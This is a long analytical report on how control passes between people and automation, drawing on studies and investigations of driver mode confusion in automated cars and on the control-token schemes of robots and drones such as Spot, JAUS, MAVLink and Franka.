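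Respondents agreed far more about the takeover request than about anything drivers did on their own initiative. This fits the idea that an explicit offer makes it clearer who is driving, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the question's wording, in which the car "asks you to take over control", almost states the answer. Even so, 6–7% thought that the car would be driving.

A survey can't show what people would do on the road, where they could feel the car respond and look at its display. The display may help less than hoped. Kim and colleagues cite three on-road studies in which drivers weren't sufficiently aware of which functions were active after a mode change, even though the car displayed the current mode. Kim also reports confusion about mode changes in an on-road study of a car with several levels of automation.

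### When the steering switches off by accident

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with a lane keeping function called Autosteer. According to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside about half, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 111 of the remaining 467, the driver's inputs had inadvertently switched off Autosteer.

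NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how these crashes happened. Autosteer resisted when the driver tried to adjust the steering. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough to override it, Autosteer switched off and stayed off, but cruise control kept the car at its set speed. The car then drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 crashes that investigators examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. None of the 111 crashes was fatal.

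In these crashes, nobody was steering. The driver thought the car was, but the car had treated a movement of the wheel as a takeover. The cruise control was still on, so the car didn't slow down, which would have been a clue that something had changed. On the USS John S. McCain, too, control of the steering was transferred separately from control of the thrust, and the person at the wheel didn't realise it.

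The investigators used vehicle data and video to infer what the drivers knew, and they say only that drivers "may have" switched Autosteer off unknowingly. They didn't count how often drivers do this without crashing, so the 111 crashes don't show how risky an accidental override is.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to update their software. One risk listed in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) is that drivers who misuse Autosteer may "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged". Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis, and the report does not give the number of drivers who made this mistake. The remedy included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, and more checks on drivers' attention.

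In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) includes mode confusion among the agency's concerns and lists 20 crashes of the kinds NHTSA had already identified. It also says that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

Automation can also stop working when the driver has done nothing. *Development and evaluation of a human machine interface to support mode awareness* (Tinga, van Zeumeren and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Boos and colleagues (2020) in which the automation failed without warning. Participants missed the failure and ended up on the hard shoulder.

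### Does it matter who starts the takeover?

A driver who decides to take over might be expected to know better who is driving than one who is interrupted by an alarm. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) compared the two situations in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, a University of Leeds simulator study with 16 drivers. During each five-minute stretch of automated driving, the driver searched for arrows on a laptop. In some trials, a recorded voice then said, "Please, take over." In others, drivers knew to take over after completing 280 searches.

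Drivers took control by holding the wheel and pressing a button, but they took over only the steering, because the cruise control stayed on throughout. In some trials the automated steering switched off at once. In others it stayed on for another 2, 7 or 15 seconds, sometimes with strong lane keeping that could work against the driver's steering.

Drivers who started the takeover themselves took 9.5 seconds on average to request control, compared with 5 seconds for those who responded to the voice. They also applied about 46% more torque to the wheel while strong lane keeping was active. Without strong lane keeping, torque did not differ significantly between the two groups.

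Maggi and colleagues suggest that drivers assumed whoever had started the takeover was in charge of the steering. Drivers who had started it steered as if they were in charge, while those who had responded to the car's request let the car guide them. If so, a driver who has just accepted control may still be leaving the steering to the car, which is a problem if the car is about to stop steering. The researchers recommend that a car keep strong control of the steering during a takeover only if the car started it.

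However, steering effort is indirect evidence of what drivers believe. The researchers acknowledge that the drivers who started the takeover may have been concentrating harder. In *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, Plum and Shi (2025) want more discussion of how well such tests measure drivers' awareness of the mode, since researchers often infer it from behaviour.

The Leeds team asked drivers to rate how much authority they had over the steering on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.1 and didn't differ significantly between the arrangements, even though the car kept much more of the steering in some than in others. Drivers physically adjusted to the car's help, but their ratings didn't reflect this. A driver sharing the steering may therefore be a poor judge of how much of it they are doing.

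### A takeover can happen in stages

A takeover request doesn't necessarily make a driver stop what they are doing. Christian Janssen of Utrecht University and colleagues proposed that drivers switch back and forth between the road and their other task before taking control. Nagaraju, Ansah and colleagues tested this in *How Will Drivers Take Back Control in Automated Vehicles?* (2021). At the University of New Hampshire, 19 students played a guessing game on a laptop while a simulated car drove itself.

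An early alert warned of a narrow road ahead, and an emergency alert followed if the student hadn't yet taken over. The students had either 15 or 30 seconds in all to press a key and take control. In 71 of 110 takeovers, they looked at the road and went back to the game before taking over. They did this 49% of the time when they had 15 seconds and 80% of the time when they had 30. In 11 of the 30-second takeovers, involving eight students, the student finished a game after the alert and started another.

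Under Regulation No. 157, a hand on the wheel and a look at the road can count as accepting control, but a driver might do both during a brief check, intending to finish a message before taking over. In the New Hampshire simulator, the student had to press a key to end the automation, so a brief check couldn't end it.

In 19 of the 110 takeovers, though, the student never pressed it, and when the time ran out the simulator switched to manual driving, giving control to someone who hadn't accepted it. A car that follows Regulation No. 157 would instead keep driving and bring itself to a stop. The students may also have been more relaxed than they would be on a road. All were aged 18 to 22, six had no driving licence, and any crash would have been in a computer game.

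### How driving assessors behaved in real traffic

Experts might keep better track of the mode. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied eight Dutch assessors, who train driving examiners, in real traffic jams in November 2024. Each assessor sat in the back of a car behind a dummy steering wheel, watching the road live on a screen, while a hidden professional driver drove. A tablet showed a white screen for manual driving, blue for automated driving, and orange or red for a takeover request. To take over, the assessor pressed two buttons on the wheel.

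The assessors thought aloud during 88 takeover requests and 43 takeovers they began themselves. They remained attentive even when the automation was supposedly driving, and they wanted to be sure each change of mode had worked. One pressed the buttons too soon, while the screen was still changing, and thought the system hadn't reacted. He or she decided to wait a second next time. Another described quickly and unconsciously checking whether the automation was on.

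Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that learners taking a driving test in such a car should have to confirm the mode after every transition. The driver would then complete the last step of the exchange, much as a pilot listens for the closing line. The advice is sensible, but the study doesn't show that it prevents mistakes. The researchers didn't measure how often the assessors were wrong about the mode, and because the wheel was a dummy, a mistake had no effect on the car.

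Accepting control also doesn't necessarily mean that a driver is ready. One assessor went "automatically" to the buttons when the screen turned red, despite perhaps not being fully prepared. Others took over and then looked around for the reason, because the car hadn't given one. They knew they were supposed to be driving, but not what they had to deal with.

### Which of these mistakes could a confirmation correct?

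A confirmation is most useful to a driver who doesn't know that anything has changed, as in the accidental Autosteer overrides. The message would have to come immediately, because most of the crashes examined in detail happened within five seconds. It should also state who controls what, for example "You are steering, and the car is controlling the speed." A driver who hears only that Autosteer is off may conclude that the cruise control is off too, as nearly half of the Delft respondents would expect after steering.

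According to Tinga and colleagues, Mirnig and colleagues (2017) reviewed academic papers and patents and found that most designs essentially showed whether the automation was on or off. Such a display can't accurately describe a partial transfer of control, however noticeable it is.

A silent failure is harder to deal with. If the car's software hasn't detected that it has stopped steering properly, it won't send a message. A separate system would first have to detect the problem, for example by checking that the car is still in its lane.

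Avoiding the transfer is sometimes better than confirming it. The other makers' systems that the US regulator tested paused lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. An accidental nudge therefore interrupts the steering help only briefly, but a driver who meant to take over may find the car steering again. Alternatively, turning the wheel could also cancel the cruise control. Drivers would probably notice the car slowing down, but it would also slow down whenever they steered firmly around a pothole.

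Confirmation helps much less when drivers know which mode is on but misunderstand what it requires of them. A driver can understand a message that Autopilot is on and still wrongly believe that they can stop watching the road. Such drivers may be among those in the largest group of Tesla crashes in NHTSA's analysis. In these 211 crashes, 13 of them fatal, the front of the car struck something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes for which NHTSA could measure this. Most of these drivers braked and steered late or not at all. They needed to understand that watching the road was still their job, and they couldn't have learned this from a message confirming a transfer, because no transfer had taken place.

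## Do spoken or step-by-step handovers help drivers?

Drivers mostly like handovers that tell them what is coming, and in a Swedish road trial they needed fewer reminders to change modes when the car prepared them in steps. The evidence that such handovers reduce confusion about who is driving is much weaker. Experiments at the University of Southampton didn't measure this confusion, and the Swedish trial found no improvement in drivers' understanding of their responsibilities.

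### Two drivers with two steering wheels

Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, studied how two people hand over control of a car when they can talk to each other. They put 40 drivers into 20 pairs of strangers. Each pair sat in a simulator built from a Land Rover, with two steering wheels, displays and sets of controls. One person drove along a motorway while the other waited, playing the part of someone in an automated car. The waiting driver clicked a button to take control.

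About once a minute, the experimenter tapped the driver on the shoulder as a signal to hand over. Each pair completed 36 handovers, in six rounds of six. In the first and last rounds they could hand over however they liked. In between, they tried four scripted methods, in an order that varied from pair to pair:

- **Checklist with readback.** The giver went through the hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action, and the receiver repeated the information.
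- **Guided questions.** The giver quizzed the receiver about the same items, for example by asking what was in the left lane.
- **Open questions.** The receiver asked the giver whatever they wanted to know.
- **Countdown.** The receiver had 60 seconds' notice and no information about the road, as in a design that Volvo had published.

In the first three methods, the giver first said "I am ready to handover" and waited for an acknowledgement, so each method included an offer and an acceptance. The methods differed in how the two drivers then talked about the road.

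In the first free round, 85% of handovers consisted only of a notification and a confirmation. The confirmation was presumably the other driver's reply, like the acceptance in the pilots' exchange. So people with no script or training came up with something close to the pilots' first two lines, and mostly stopped there.

After drivers had practised the four methods, the share of these bare exchanges fell to 30%. Handovers that mixed several methods rose from 4% to 25%, and drivers passed on an average of 1.6 kinds of information per handover, up from 0.39. Nobody used readback in either free round.

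Clark and colleagues take the change as a sign that training could work. They may be right, but the second free round always came straight after the scripts, so drivers may have been copying what they had just done. The evidence would be more convincing if drivers still talked this way a month later.

### Why did drivers dislike readback?

The drivers rated both checklist methods as significantly more demanding and less usable than open questions or the countdown. Open questions and the countdown didn't differ significantly on either measure. Drivers also found the readback checklist less satisfying than open questions or the countdown.

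Their written comments explain some of this. The table counts how often each theme came up.

| Method | Safe | Inefficient | Frustrating | Unsafe | Stressful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist with readback | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided questions | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Open questions | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Countdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

One driver called repeating things back "annoying and time consuming", while another said it made them aware of the situation. In six comments, drivers called readback unnecessary, and in ten they praised open questions for letting them find out what they personally wanted to know. A handover can evidently score well for usability even when its users think it is unsafe. The countdown was easy to use, but some drivers felt rushed, and one admitted to not always checking everything before taking over.

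These results are sometimes a poor guide to the pilots' exchange, because the drivers were reading back facts about the journey. Repeating the fuel level is tedious when the driver can see the gauge, but saying "I have control" takes a second and tells the other person something they can't read off a gauge. Drivers who never chose to repeat a checklist still chose to confirm the handover itself in most of their first free handovers.

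The method also affected steering. In the first five seconds after a handover, cars moved sideways faster after guided questions than after readback or open questions. Clark and colleagues suggest that the guided questions had made the new driver look around. If so, a method that makes people examine the traffic may briefly make them worse at staying in lane. With every method, speed dipped for about two seconds and then recovered.

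The experiment didn't measure whether either driver was confused about who had control. The researchers could have counted any cases where the giver let go after hearing a reply but before the receiver had clicked the button. Confusion may have been rare, since both people were sober, awake and facing the road, and had handed over control a minute earlier. A driver who had spent half an hour watching a film would be a harder test.

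### A car that waits for "I am ready"

The next step was to give the giver's part to a machine. Clark (2020), in *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis, describes a spoken assistant called Steeri, which appears as a face on a display projected near the bottom of the windscreen. In its fullest version, a takeover that isn't urgent goes like this:

1. Steeri tells the driver that they will have to take control soon and should get ready.
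2. It invites questions, for instance about hazards, the weather or the distance to the exit, and answers them.
3. The driver says, "I am ready to take control."
4. Steeri asks the driver to press a button on the end of the indicator stalk.
5. The driver presses it and takes over, and Steeri confirms that the driver is in control.

This is close to a complete positive exchange. It also separates being ready from taking control, since the spoken sentence doesn't switch anything by itself. That is a sensible precaution in a car, where the software could mistake speech from a passenger or the radio for an answer. The test didn't examine such mistakes, because a hidden researcher listened to the drivers and chose Steeri's replies.

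Clark tested the idea on 46 drivers aged 22 to 75. Each tried three interfaces in a simulator: a control version based on a Cadillac system, with a coloured light, beeps and brief spoken prompts; Steeri without questions; and Steeri with questions. With each interface, drivers took over four times, twice routinely and twice in an emergency. In the emergencies, the car told drivers to put down their book or phone and watch the road, the automation switched off one to ten seconds later, and drivers took the wheel without any exchange.

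Of the 46 drivers, 38 liked the control version least, and 29 preferred Steeri with questions. Drivers trusted both versions of Steeri more than the control, and rated them better for acceptance, workload and communication. With Steeri, they also turned the wheel slightly less after taking over, which may mean they had better control of the car.

It's hard to say how much the spoken acceptance contributed. Both versions of Steeri added a face, fuller sentences and more information to the control version, and any of these could explain the higher ratings. The closest comparison is between Steeri with questions, where the driver announced that they were ready, and Steeri without questions. Of all the ratings and driving measures, only the communication rating differed significantly. Some drivers also said they liked the questions because they relieved boredom. Again, nobody measured whether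 drivers knew who was driving.

### MEDIATOR's three signals

MEDIATOR, a four-year European research project that ended in 2023, tried to make every change of control follow the same pattern. Its software was meant to continuously assess whether the driver or the automation was fitter to drive, and to arrange a transfer when that changed. More than 200 people took part in its trials, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results.

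van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines safe HMI design*, call the pattern a "transfer ritual". It consists of three increasingly urgent signals with two intervals between them, and the transfer happens at the third. The order never changes, so that drivers can learn it, but the timing and the type of signal depend on the situation. In one test car, the signals came 30, 10 and 3 seconds before the automation ended.

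During both intervals, the system monitors the driver. If the driver seems unfit, the next signal comes sooner and may be stronger. If that doesn't help, the system takes further steps to rouse them. A driver who is ready early can skip the remaining steps by changing mode at once. The handover is therefore more like a series of offers, each followed by a check on the driver, than a single exchange.

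The project's first test, with six people, showed that a warning alone wasn't enough. Participants didn't know what they were supposed to do after the initial wake-up signal, and said they would have liked confirmation that the handover had succeeded. The designers then added a preparation stage, with a vibrating seat and messages on the windscreen.

They later added a row of lights on the steering wheel that went out one by one before a planned transfer, with a ticking sound. In a simulator study with 24 people, 67% ranked this version first, ahead of lights on the windscreen and a basic display, but the differences in usability scores weren't statistically significant.

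### Did the ritual work on the road?

The largest of MEDIATOR's three road trials took place near Linköping in Sweden. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes a right-hand-drive Jeep in which a professional driver did all the driving. The participant sat on the left with a dummy wheel and pedals, and pretended the car was automated. Fifty people were to make the 82-kilometre trip twice, once with the full MEDIATOR interface and once with a simpler one that used icons and sounds.

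The participants had to change modes themselves when the car prompted them. If they didn't, an experimenter in the back seat told them to. The table shows how often the experimenter did so in three of the transfers.

| Transfer | Participants with data | Reminders, simple interface | Reminders, MEDIATOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, from standby to assisted driving | 43 | 21 | 8 |
| Sudden, from assisted to manual driving | 41 | 40 | 32 |
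| From assisted driving to standby, once it became available | 44 | 22 | 7 |

(In standby, the driver could do something else but had to take over within seconds of a request, as at Level 3. Assisted driving was like Level 2.)

The first row is the best evidence for a step-by-step handover. With more preparation, far more people did what the car asked. Participants also found the reason for this planned transfer clearer. The third row suggests that an explicit offer also helps in the other direction, since MEDIATOR proposed the change while the simpler interface only showed that it was possible.

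When assisted driving failed suddenly, most participants needed a reminder with either interface. There was no time for a step-by-step handover, so drivers got only a beep, and MEDIATOR also gave a message that the lane markings were poor. Participants may have been slow partly because they weren't really driving and someone else was keeping them safe.

The comparison also can't show whether the three signals themselves caused the difference, because the two interfaces differed in other ways. Drivers chose the mode with a gear lever in MEDIATOR and with a touchscreen slider in the simpler interface. MEDIATOR also had coloured lighting and a countdown to the next change.

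Fiorentino and colleagues tested for mode confusion by asking people which tasks were compulsory and which activities were allowed in each mode. The interface made no difference to the number of correct answers. With either interface, people did worse on the two most automated modes, which were also the least familiar. But they felt more aware of how long they had until their responsibilities changed with MEDIATOR.

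The questions tested whether participants had learned the rules of each mode, so this disappointing result doesn't show that the ritual failed to tell people who was driving. Someone can know that standby has just ended and still be wrong about whether standby allows sleeping. Measuring momentary confusion would have required asking participants during the drive, just after a transfer.

In interviews, some participants said that with the simpler interface they couldn't tell whether a crossed-out steering wheel meant that a function was already off, that they should turn it off, or that they should take their hands off the wheel. Eight people with MEDIATOR and 13 with the simpler interface were unsure how urgent a request was. Pilots avoid this kind of problem by agreeing in advance on the words they will use.

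The trial also shows that a handover can do little to make a tired driver fit to drive. Thirteen participants arrived straight from a night shift. After a wake-up message near the end of the most automated mode, reported sleepiness fell by an average of 0.57 points on a nine-point scale, but by only 0.26 points among the shift workers. The message may not have caused all of the fall, because people had begun to feel more alert before it, as the car approached the city.

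### What if the driver disagrees?

Pilots' procedure for exchanging control has no step for settling disagreements, because the pilot in command has final authority. MEDIATOR's designers expected drivers to sometimes reject the mode the car recommends, and wrote a negotiation routine for when a fit driver does so.

The car persuades the driver gently when only comfort is at stake, but it presses harder when safety is, and may limit its speed or acceleration if the driver persists. The designers also considered rewarding drivers who usually follow the advice, for example with better parking at their destination. Van Grondelle and colleagues report that rewards work better than penalties, but that finding comes mainly from early design work. The larger simulator and road studies didn't specifically test the routine.

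One gear lever blocks modes that aren't available and resists those that the car advises against. The driver can still choose a mode the car advises against, but must do so deliberately. Designers call an intentional obstacle like this "friction", and it makes accidental transfers less likely. The long or double press that UN rules require for switching off a lane keeping system has the same purpose.

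Friction makes choosing a mode less convenient, and many of MEDIATOR's participants said they would rather use a touchscreen. The lever's awkward position in the test car, behind the car's real lever, may have put them off. A touchscreen is quick and familiar, but the crew of the USS John S. McCain probably transferred steering control by mistake on one.

### How far does the car travel during an exchange?

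At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres per second, or about 108 metres during a three-second exchange. Suppose each line takes one second and the car hands over control as soon as the driver accepts.

| Line | Who is driving | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Car: "Take the controls." | Car | 36 m |
| Driver: "I have the controls." | Car | 36 m |
| Car: "You have the controls." | Driver | 36 m |

The confirmation doesn't delay the transfer, because the driver is already in control when the car speaks this last line. It takes only a second of the driver's attention. The first two lines take time, but the driver would need much of it anyway to put down a phone and take hold of the wheel. In an earlier experiment that Clark and colleagues cite, drivers under no time pressure took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over, with a median of about 4.6 seconds.

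When a handover is predictable, the car can start the exchange earlier. At 130 km/h, MEDIATOR's signals at 30, 10 and 3 seconds would come 1,083, 361 and 108 metres before the automation ended. An exchange that started at the 3-second signal would just fit, with no time to repeat anything. Starting at the 10-second signal would leave seven seconds to ask again or begin slowing down. The ten seconds that drivers normally have to respond under UN rules would also be enough.

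In an emergency, the same three seconds could be disastrous. Imagine that a driver looks up and sees a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead, and that the automation hasn't noticed it. Braking immediately at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, the driver would come to rest in about 82 metres. If the car insisted on finishing the exchange first, only 42 metres would remain, and the car would hit the lorry at about 91 km/h. (The distance and braking rate are illustrative.)

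An override must therefore work without a conversation, as it does for a flight instructor, though the car can still announce the change afterwards.

### Will drivers answer without thinking?

Perhaps the most serious objection to spoken confirmation is that it will become a reflex. Someone who takes over twice a day on 220 working days a year will say "I have the controls" 440 times. At three seconds an exchange, this takes only 22 minutes a year, but within a few months they will probably be saying it without listening. Similarly, one of the Dutch driving assessors went for the takeover buttons automatically when the screen turned red.

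The experiments were too short to show how quickly this happens. Clark's drivers used each version of Steeri for about 20 minutes, and the Swedish participants made each trip once. People who enjoyed talking to a car at first might tire of it after months of daily use.

Habit can be useful, though. The FAA wants student pilots to learn the exchange early so that it becomes habitual. A reflexive reply still shows that somebody heard the offer, and a driver who says "I have the controls" out of habit may also take the wheel out of habit. But it is dangerous to treat the reply as proof that the driver has looked at the road. A car could avoid this by also requiring hands on the wheel and eyes on the traffic before it gives up control.

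The car could also ask a question whose answer changes, such as which lane the driver is in, so that reciting a formula wouldn't work. But drivers in Clark and colleagues' study found this kind of guided questioning demanding, and their cars moved sideways faster after it. It might be worth the trouble when the driver has been asleep, but too much when they have looked away for a minute. After the Swedish trial, there was a request for a similar check, in which drivers who had been sleepy would have to confirm that they had seen a warning and knew to be careful.

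Drivers may also switch the feature off if it annoys them. Given the two-driver experiment, this is a reasonable concern for long checklists, but less so for a short exchange, which drivers used by choice. In Sweden, the older the participants were, the more demanding they found MEDIATOR compared with the simpler interface. Adding more lights, messages and voices to every takeover could discourage some of the people it is supposed to help from using the feature.

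A reasonable compromise would be to keep the lines about control short and compulsory in planned transfers, and let drivers ask for any other information. Van Grondelle and colleagues recommend that the ritual be similar in all cars but that drivers be able to adjust its timing, partly because some participants thought the signals took too long. Standard wording matters more than standard timing, since a driver can cope with a request that comes five seconds earlier than usual but may not know what an unfamiliar symbol means.

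## How do robots settle whose commands they obey?

Many robots use a control token, a software permission that only one party can hold at a time. The robot obeys the holder's commands and rejects everyone else's. Some schemes also require the holder to keep sending a signal, so a broken link doesn't leave the robot reserved for somebody who can't reach it.

In a training aircraft, both sticks work whatever the pilots have agreed, so the spoken exchange can only change what the pilots believe and do. A robot that uses a token obeys only the operator who holds the token, even if another operator also thinks they are driving. This prevents most overlaps in control but not gaps, since a robot may have no holder, or a holder who thinks somebody else is driving.

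### What happens when an operator's link drops?

Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, part of the developer documentation for the four-legged robot Spot, calls the token a lease. Each new lease has a higher number than the one before, and each command includes the number of its sender's lease.

Suppose Ana is driving a Spot around a warehouse with lease 5. Her tablet renews the lease every second, and after three seconds without a renewal other people can acquire it. (The times are illustrative.)

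| Time | Event | Who owns the lease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot receives Ana's last renewal, and her link drops | Ana |
| 0.5 s | Ana taps "walk forward", but the command gets stuck in the network | Ana |
| 3 s | The lease becomes stale | Ana, until somebody else acquires it |
| 5 s | Ben acquires lease 6 | Ben |
| 6 s | Ben makes the robot sit so that a technician can reach it | Ben |
| 8 s | Ana's link recovers, and "walk forward" arrives with the number 5 | Ben |
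| 8.1 s | The robot rejects the command, and its reply identifies Ben as the owner | Ben |

If the robot had obeyed Ana's late command, it would have stood up and walked off while the technician was beside it. Checking that the command came from a genuine operator wouldn't have prevented this, because Ana was the rightful owner when she sent it. The robot needs to check whether she is still the owner, which it can do by comparing 5 with 6.

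The comparison doesn't stop every late command. If Ana's link had recovered after four seconds, before Ben did anything, her lease would have become "fresh" again under Boston Dynamics' rules. Her "walk forward" command, though more than three seconds old, would then have carried the current number. Stopping it would also require giving the command its own expiry time.

In this example, nobody could control the robot for five seconds. A shorter limit would have let Ben take control sooner, but if it is too short, Ana could lose the robot to somebody else after a moment of interference. Spot's rules reduce this risk a little, because a stale lease stays with its owner until another person acquires it.

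### Taking Spot's lease by force

Normally, an operator returns the lease when finished, and the next operator acquires it. Someone can also take the lease by force from an owner who is still active, but Boston Dynamics reserves this for "a human who is aware of what they're taking control from".

The software can't check what anyone is aware of, so this safeguard depends on users' customs, which vary. DroneDeploy documents a tool for Spot whose "acquire" function takes the lease by force if another program owns it. UW Robot Learning's *Sending Commands to Boston Dynamics Spot* (2021), a laboratory tutorial, includes a forced takeover in its ordinary startup steps. If everyone in a laboratory follows that tutorial, whoever started a program last controls the robot.

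Boston Dynamics describes no message that tells the former owner that someone has taken over. The former owner finds out when the robot rejects their next command, which may not be for a while if they are just watching the robot walk to its destination. Their software could presumably detect the takeover sooner, when a renewal fails, but it would then have to alert them.

Leases can also cover the arm, the gripper or the legs separately. This is useful when one program walks the robot while another holds an object, but it allows the kind of split in control that confused the crew of the USS John S. McCain. An operator may know they have a lease but be wrong about which part of the robot it covers.

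### JAUS, where the highest authority wins

SAE International's *JAUS Core Service Set* (JAUS stands for Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems) is a standard for software in unmanned vehicles. Its Access Control service manages exclusive control of a machine, and OpenJAUS's reference to the standard lists the service's messages.

An operator's station sends Request Control with a number representing its authority, and the robot answers with Confirm Control. To give up control, the station in control sends Release Control, and the robot replies with Reject Control. Despite its name, this message reports either that control was released or that the robot couldn't process the release, according to OpenJAUS's *RejectControl*.

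The robot must always give control to the requester with the highest authority. A supervisor with a code of 200 can therefore take control from an operator with a code of 100 without the operator's consent. Flight instructors can do the same, but the FAA expects them to announce it.

Exclusive control has an odd exception. Under OpenJAUS's *RequestControl* (2019), the robot ignores commands from everyone but the holder "unless from a component with higher authority". Taken literally, this would let the supervisor send commands without requesting control first, and both people would then be driving.

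If the holder's time runs out, a JAUS robot sends the holder's station a "control released" message, a notice that Boston Dynamics doesn't describe. The station has probably just lost its link, so the message may well not arrive. As with the pilots' exchange, no further message could guarantee that both sides know that control has been released.

### MAVLink, where the drone asks the current pilot

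MAVLink is a set of standard messages that many small drones exchange with their ground stations. Its *Dialect*, a list of draft messages, includes a command for requesting control of a drone. The MAVLink project warns against using the draft in finished products, and in early December 2026 the command still wasn't in the common set.

In peterbarker's *development.xml*, a developers' discussion from 2026, one participant described a flight between two distant landing sites, with an operator at each who can see only their own. Suppose Ana has launched the drone and Ben is to land it. If Ana's station has told the drone to ask her before anyone else takes over, the handover goes like this:

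1. Ben's station asks the drone for control.
2. The drone refuses, and forwards the request to Ana's station.
3. Ana's station acknowledges the message and shows her the request.
4. Ana agrees, and her station tells the drone to allow takeovers.
5. The drone broadcasts that Ana is in control and that takeovers are allowed.
6. Ben's station asks again, and the drone accepts.
7. The drone broadcasts that Ben is in control, and keeps repeating this about once a second.

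Ben has ten seconds to ask again. After that, Ana's station withdraws the permission and he has to start over.

This is fairly close to the pilots' exchange. Ana consents, Ben accepts, and both their stations then receive a message naming the new controller. Ana also keeps control until Ben takes over, so someone is always in control.

Ana could instead release control when she sees the request. MAVLink's *Multi GCS protocol* ("GCS" means ground control station), a draft guide, shows both methods and notes that releasing control leaves the drone with no controller until Ben asks again. A reviewer of the draft pointed out that a drone without a controller accepts commands from any station. In the meantime, two people could therefore send it conflicting commands.

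The same reviewer wanted the guide to cover lost links and suggested two stages. After a short break in the link, the drone would allow takeovers, and after a longer one it would have no controller. This was meant to stop a switched-off station from keeping control, while ensuring that a drone didn't lose its controller as soon as it flew out of range.

Pilots who use these MAVLink messages are still supposed to "coordinate safe handover offline", meaning by talking to each other outside the protocol. Davidsastresas (2025), a developer who added the scheme to the ground-station program QGroundControl, also assumes that the operators are in contact and working together. If Ana and Ben can't talk, the software can still transfer control, but Ana can't tell Ben about the gusty wind she noticed on the way.

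Some developers want a way to take over that doesn't depend on permission. peterbarker records a suggestion for a simple "steal control" function that always works, but also a warning that users mustn't take control of vehicles by accident. It's hard to satisfy both. *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) lists an optional future feature in which moving a joystick far enough would take control automatically, much as turning the wheel overrides an automated car. However, somebody who knocks a joystick may be kilometres from the drone and not looking at the screen.

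### Franka's button on the robot

Franka Robotics' *Operating Manual Franka Research 3* (2026) describes a token for the company's research arm. Only the token's holder can run tasks, unlock the joints or edit settings. Anyone who logs in can take the token if it's free. If it isn't, they can request it, and the holder grants or denies the request on screen. To force a takeover, a person has to walk over to the arm.

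If the holder is away, a new user can choose to enforce control and then has 30 seconds, by default, to press a circle-shaped button on the arm. Meanwhile, the holder receives a notice and, according to Franka Robotics, can confirm or deny the takeover. The manual doesn't explain what happens if the holder denies it and the new user presses the button anyway. panda_py, a software library for the arm, describes the button as proof of physical access and allows a forced takeover even when somebody else is in control.

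Requiring physical access is a much stronger check than asking that a human be aware, because someone standing at the arm can see whether another person's hand is in the way and someone logging in from another building can't. Pressing the button doesn't prove that the person looked, but it does mean they were close enough to look.

Anyone can stop a task or lock the brakes without holding the token. This distinction makes sense for a machine that is usually safe when it stops, because a mistaken stop wastes some time, while a mistaken start could injure someone. A drone has no equally safe command that everyone could be allowed to use.

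Other machines can also hold the arm's token through a fieldbus, an industrial network. When a person takes over from one of these machines, the token transfers without a request. This makes sense because a machine can't answer a dialog box, but whoever is responsible for the machine may need a separate notice.

Franka Robotics says its single point of control exists to meet safety and regulatory standards. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO published a new edition of its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, in February 2025. IDEC, which makes industrial controls, lists a section on "Local control, remote control, and single point-of-control" among the additions. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the US standards body ANSI, explains a related rule on the switch that selects the robot's mode. Each position should be clearly identifiable and allow only one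 control or operating mode, and users should be able to lock the switch in place, for instance with a key.

Rules that determine whose commands count protect a technician using a handheld control beside a robot arm, because they stop a colleague in an office from starting it. The colleague may still not know why the arm isn't responding.

The four schemes treat the person who is losing control quite differently.

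| Scheme | Can the holder refuse? | What the holder is told | If the holder goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | Not if the other person uses force | The robot's rejection of their next command | Others can acquire the stale lease |
| JAUS | Not if the other station has higher authority | "Control released", after a release or timeout | The robot releases control |
| MAVLink draft | Yes, unless they have allowed takeovers | The request, then a broadcast naming the new controller | Reviewers were still discussing it |
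| Franka | Yes, for an ordinary request | A request or a notice of enforcement on screen | Somebody at the arm can enforce control |

### Can people still be wrong about who has control?

A token determines who has control, but people can still be wrong about who has it unless something shows them the transfer and they understand it. The McCain's helmsman was wrong about who had control even though his screen was correct.

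In the QGroundControl update that Davidsastresas proposed in June 2026, an icon shows whether any station controls the drone and whether the user's own station does. For a station with no role, an open padlock means the user can take control immediately, and a closed one means they have to ask. The program also stops sending joystick movements when another station is in control.

The faults listed in the same update show how a display can mislead people even when the token works. A request's countdown could keep running after the other pilot had released control, or restart from an old value when the user reopened the window. The remaining quirk is that Ana sees the question again if Ben's station repeats its request after she has agreed. The drone is still allowing the takeover, but she could reasonably think her first answer hadn't worked.

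Another problem concerns secondary stations, which can send a drone missions and other commands but can't steer it by hand. The protocol stores them as a continuous range of numbers, so a user who enters stations 200 and 254 also admits the 53 numbers in between. The update adds a warning about this. Without it, a pilot who knows they are the main controller could still be wrong about who else can change the drone's route.

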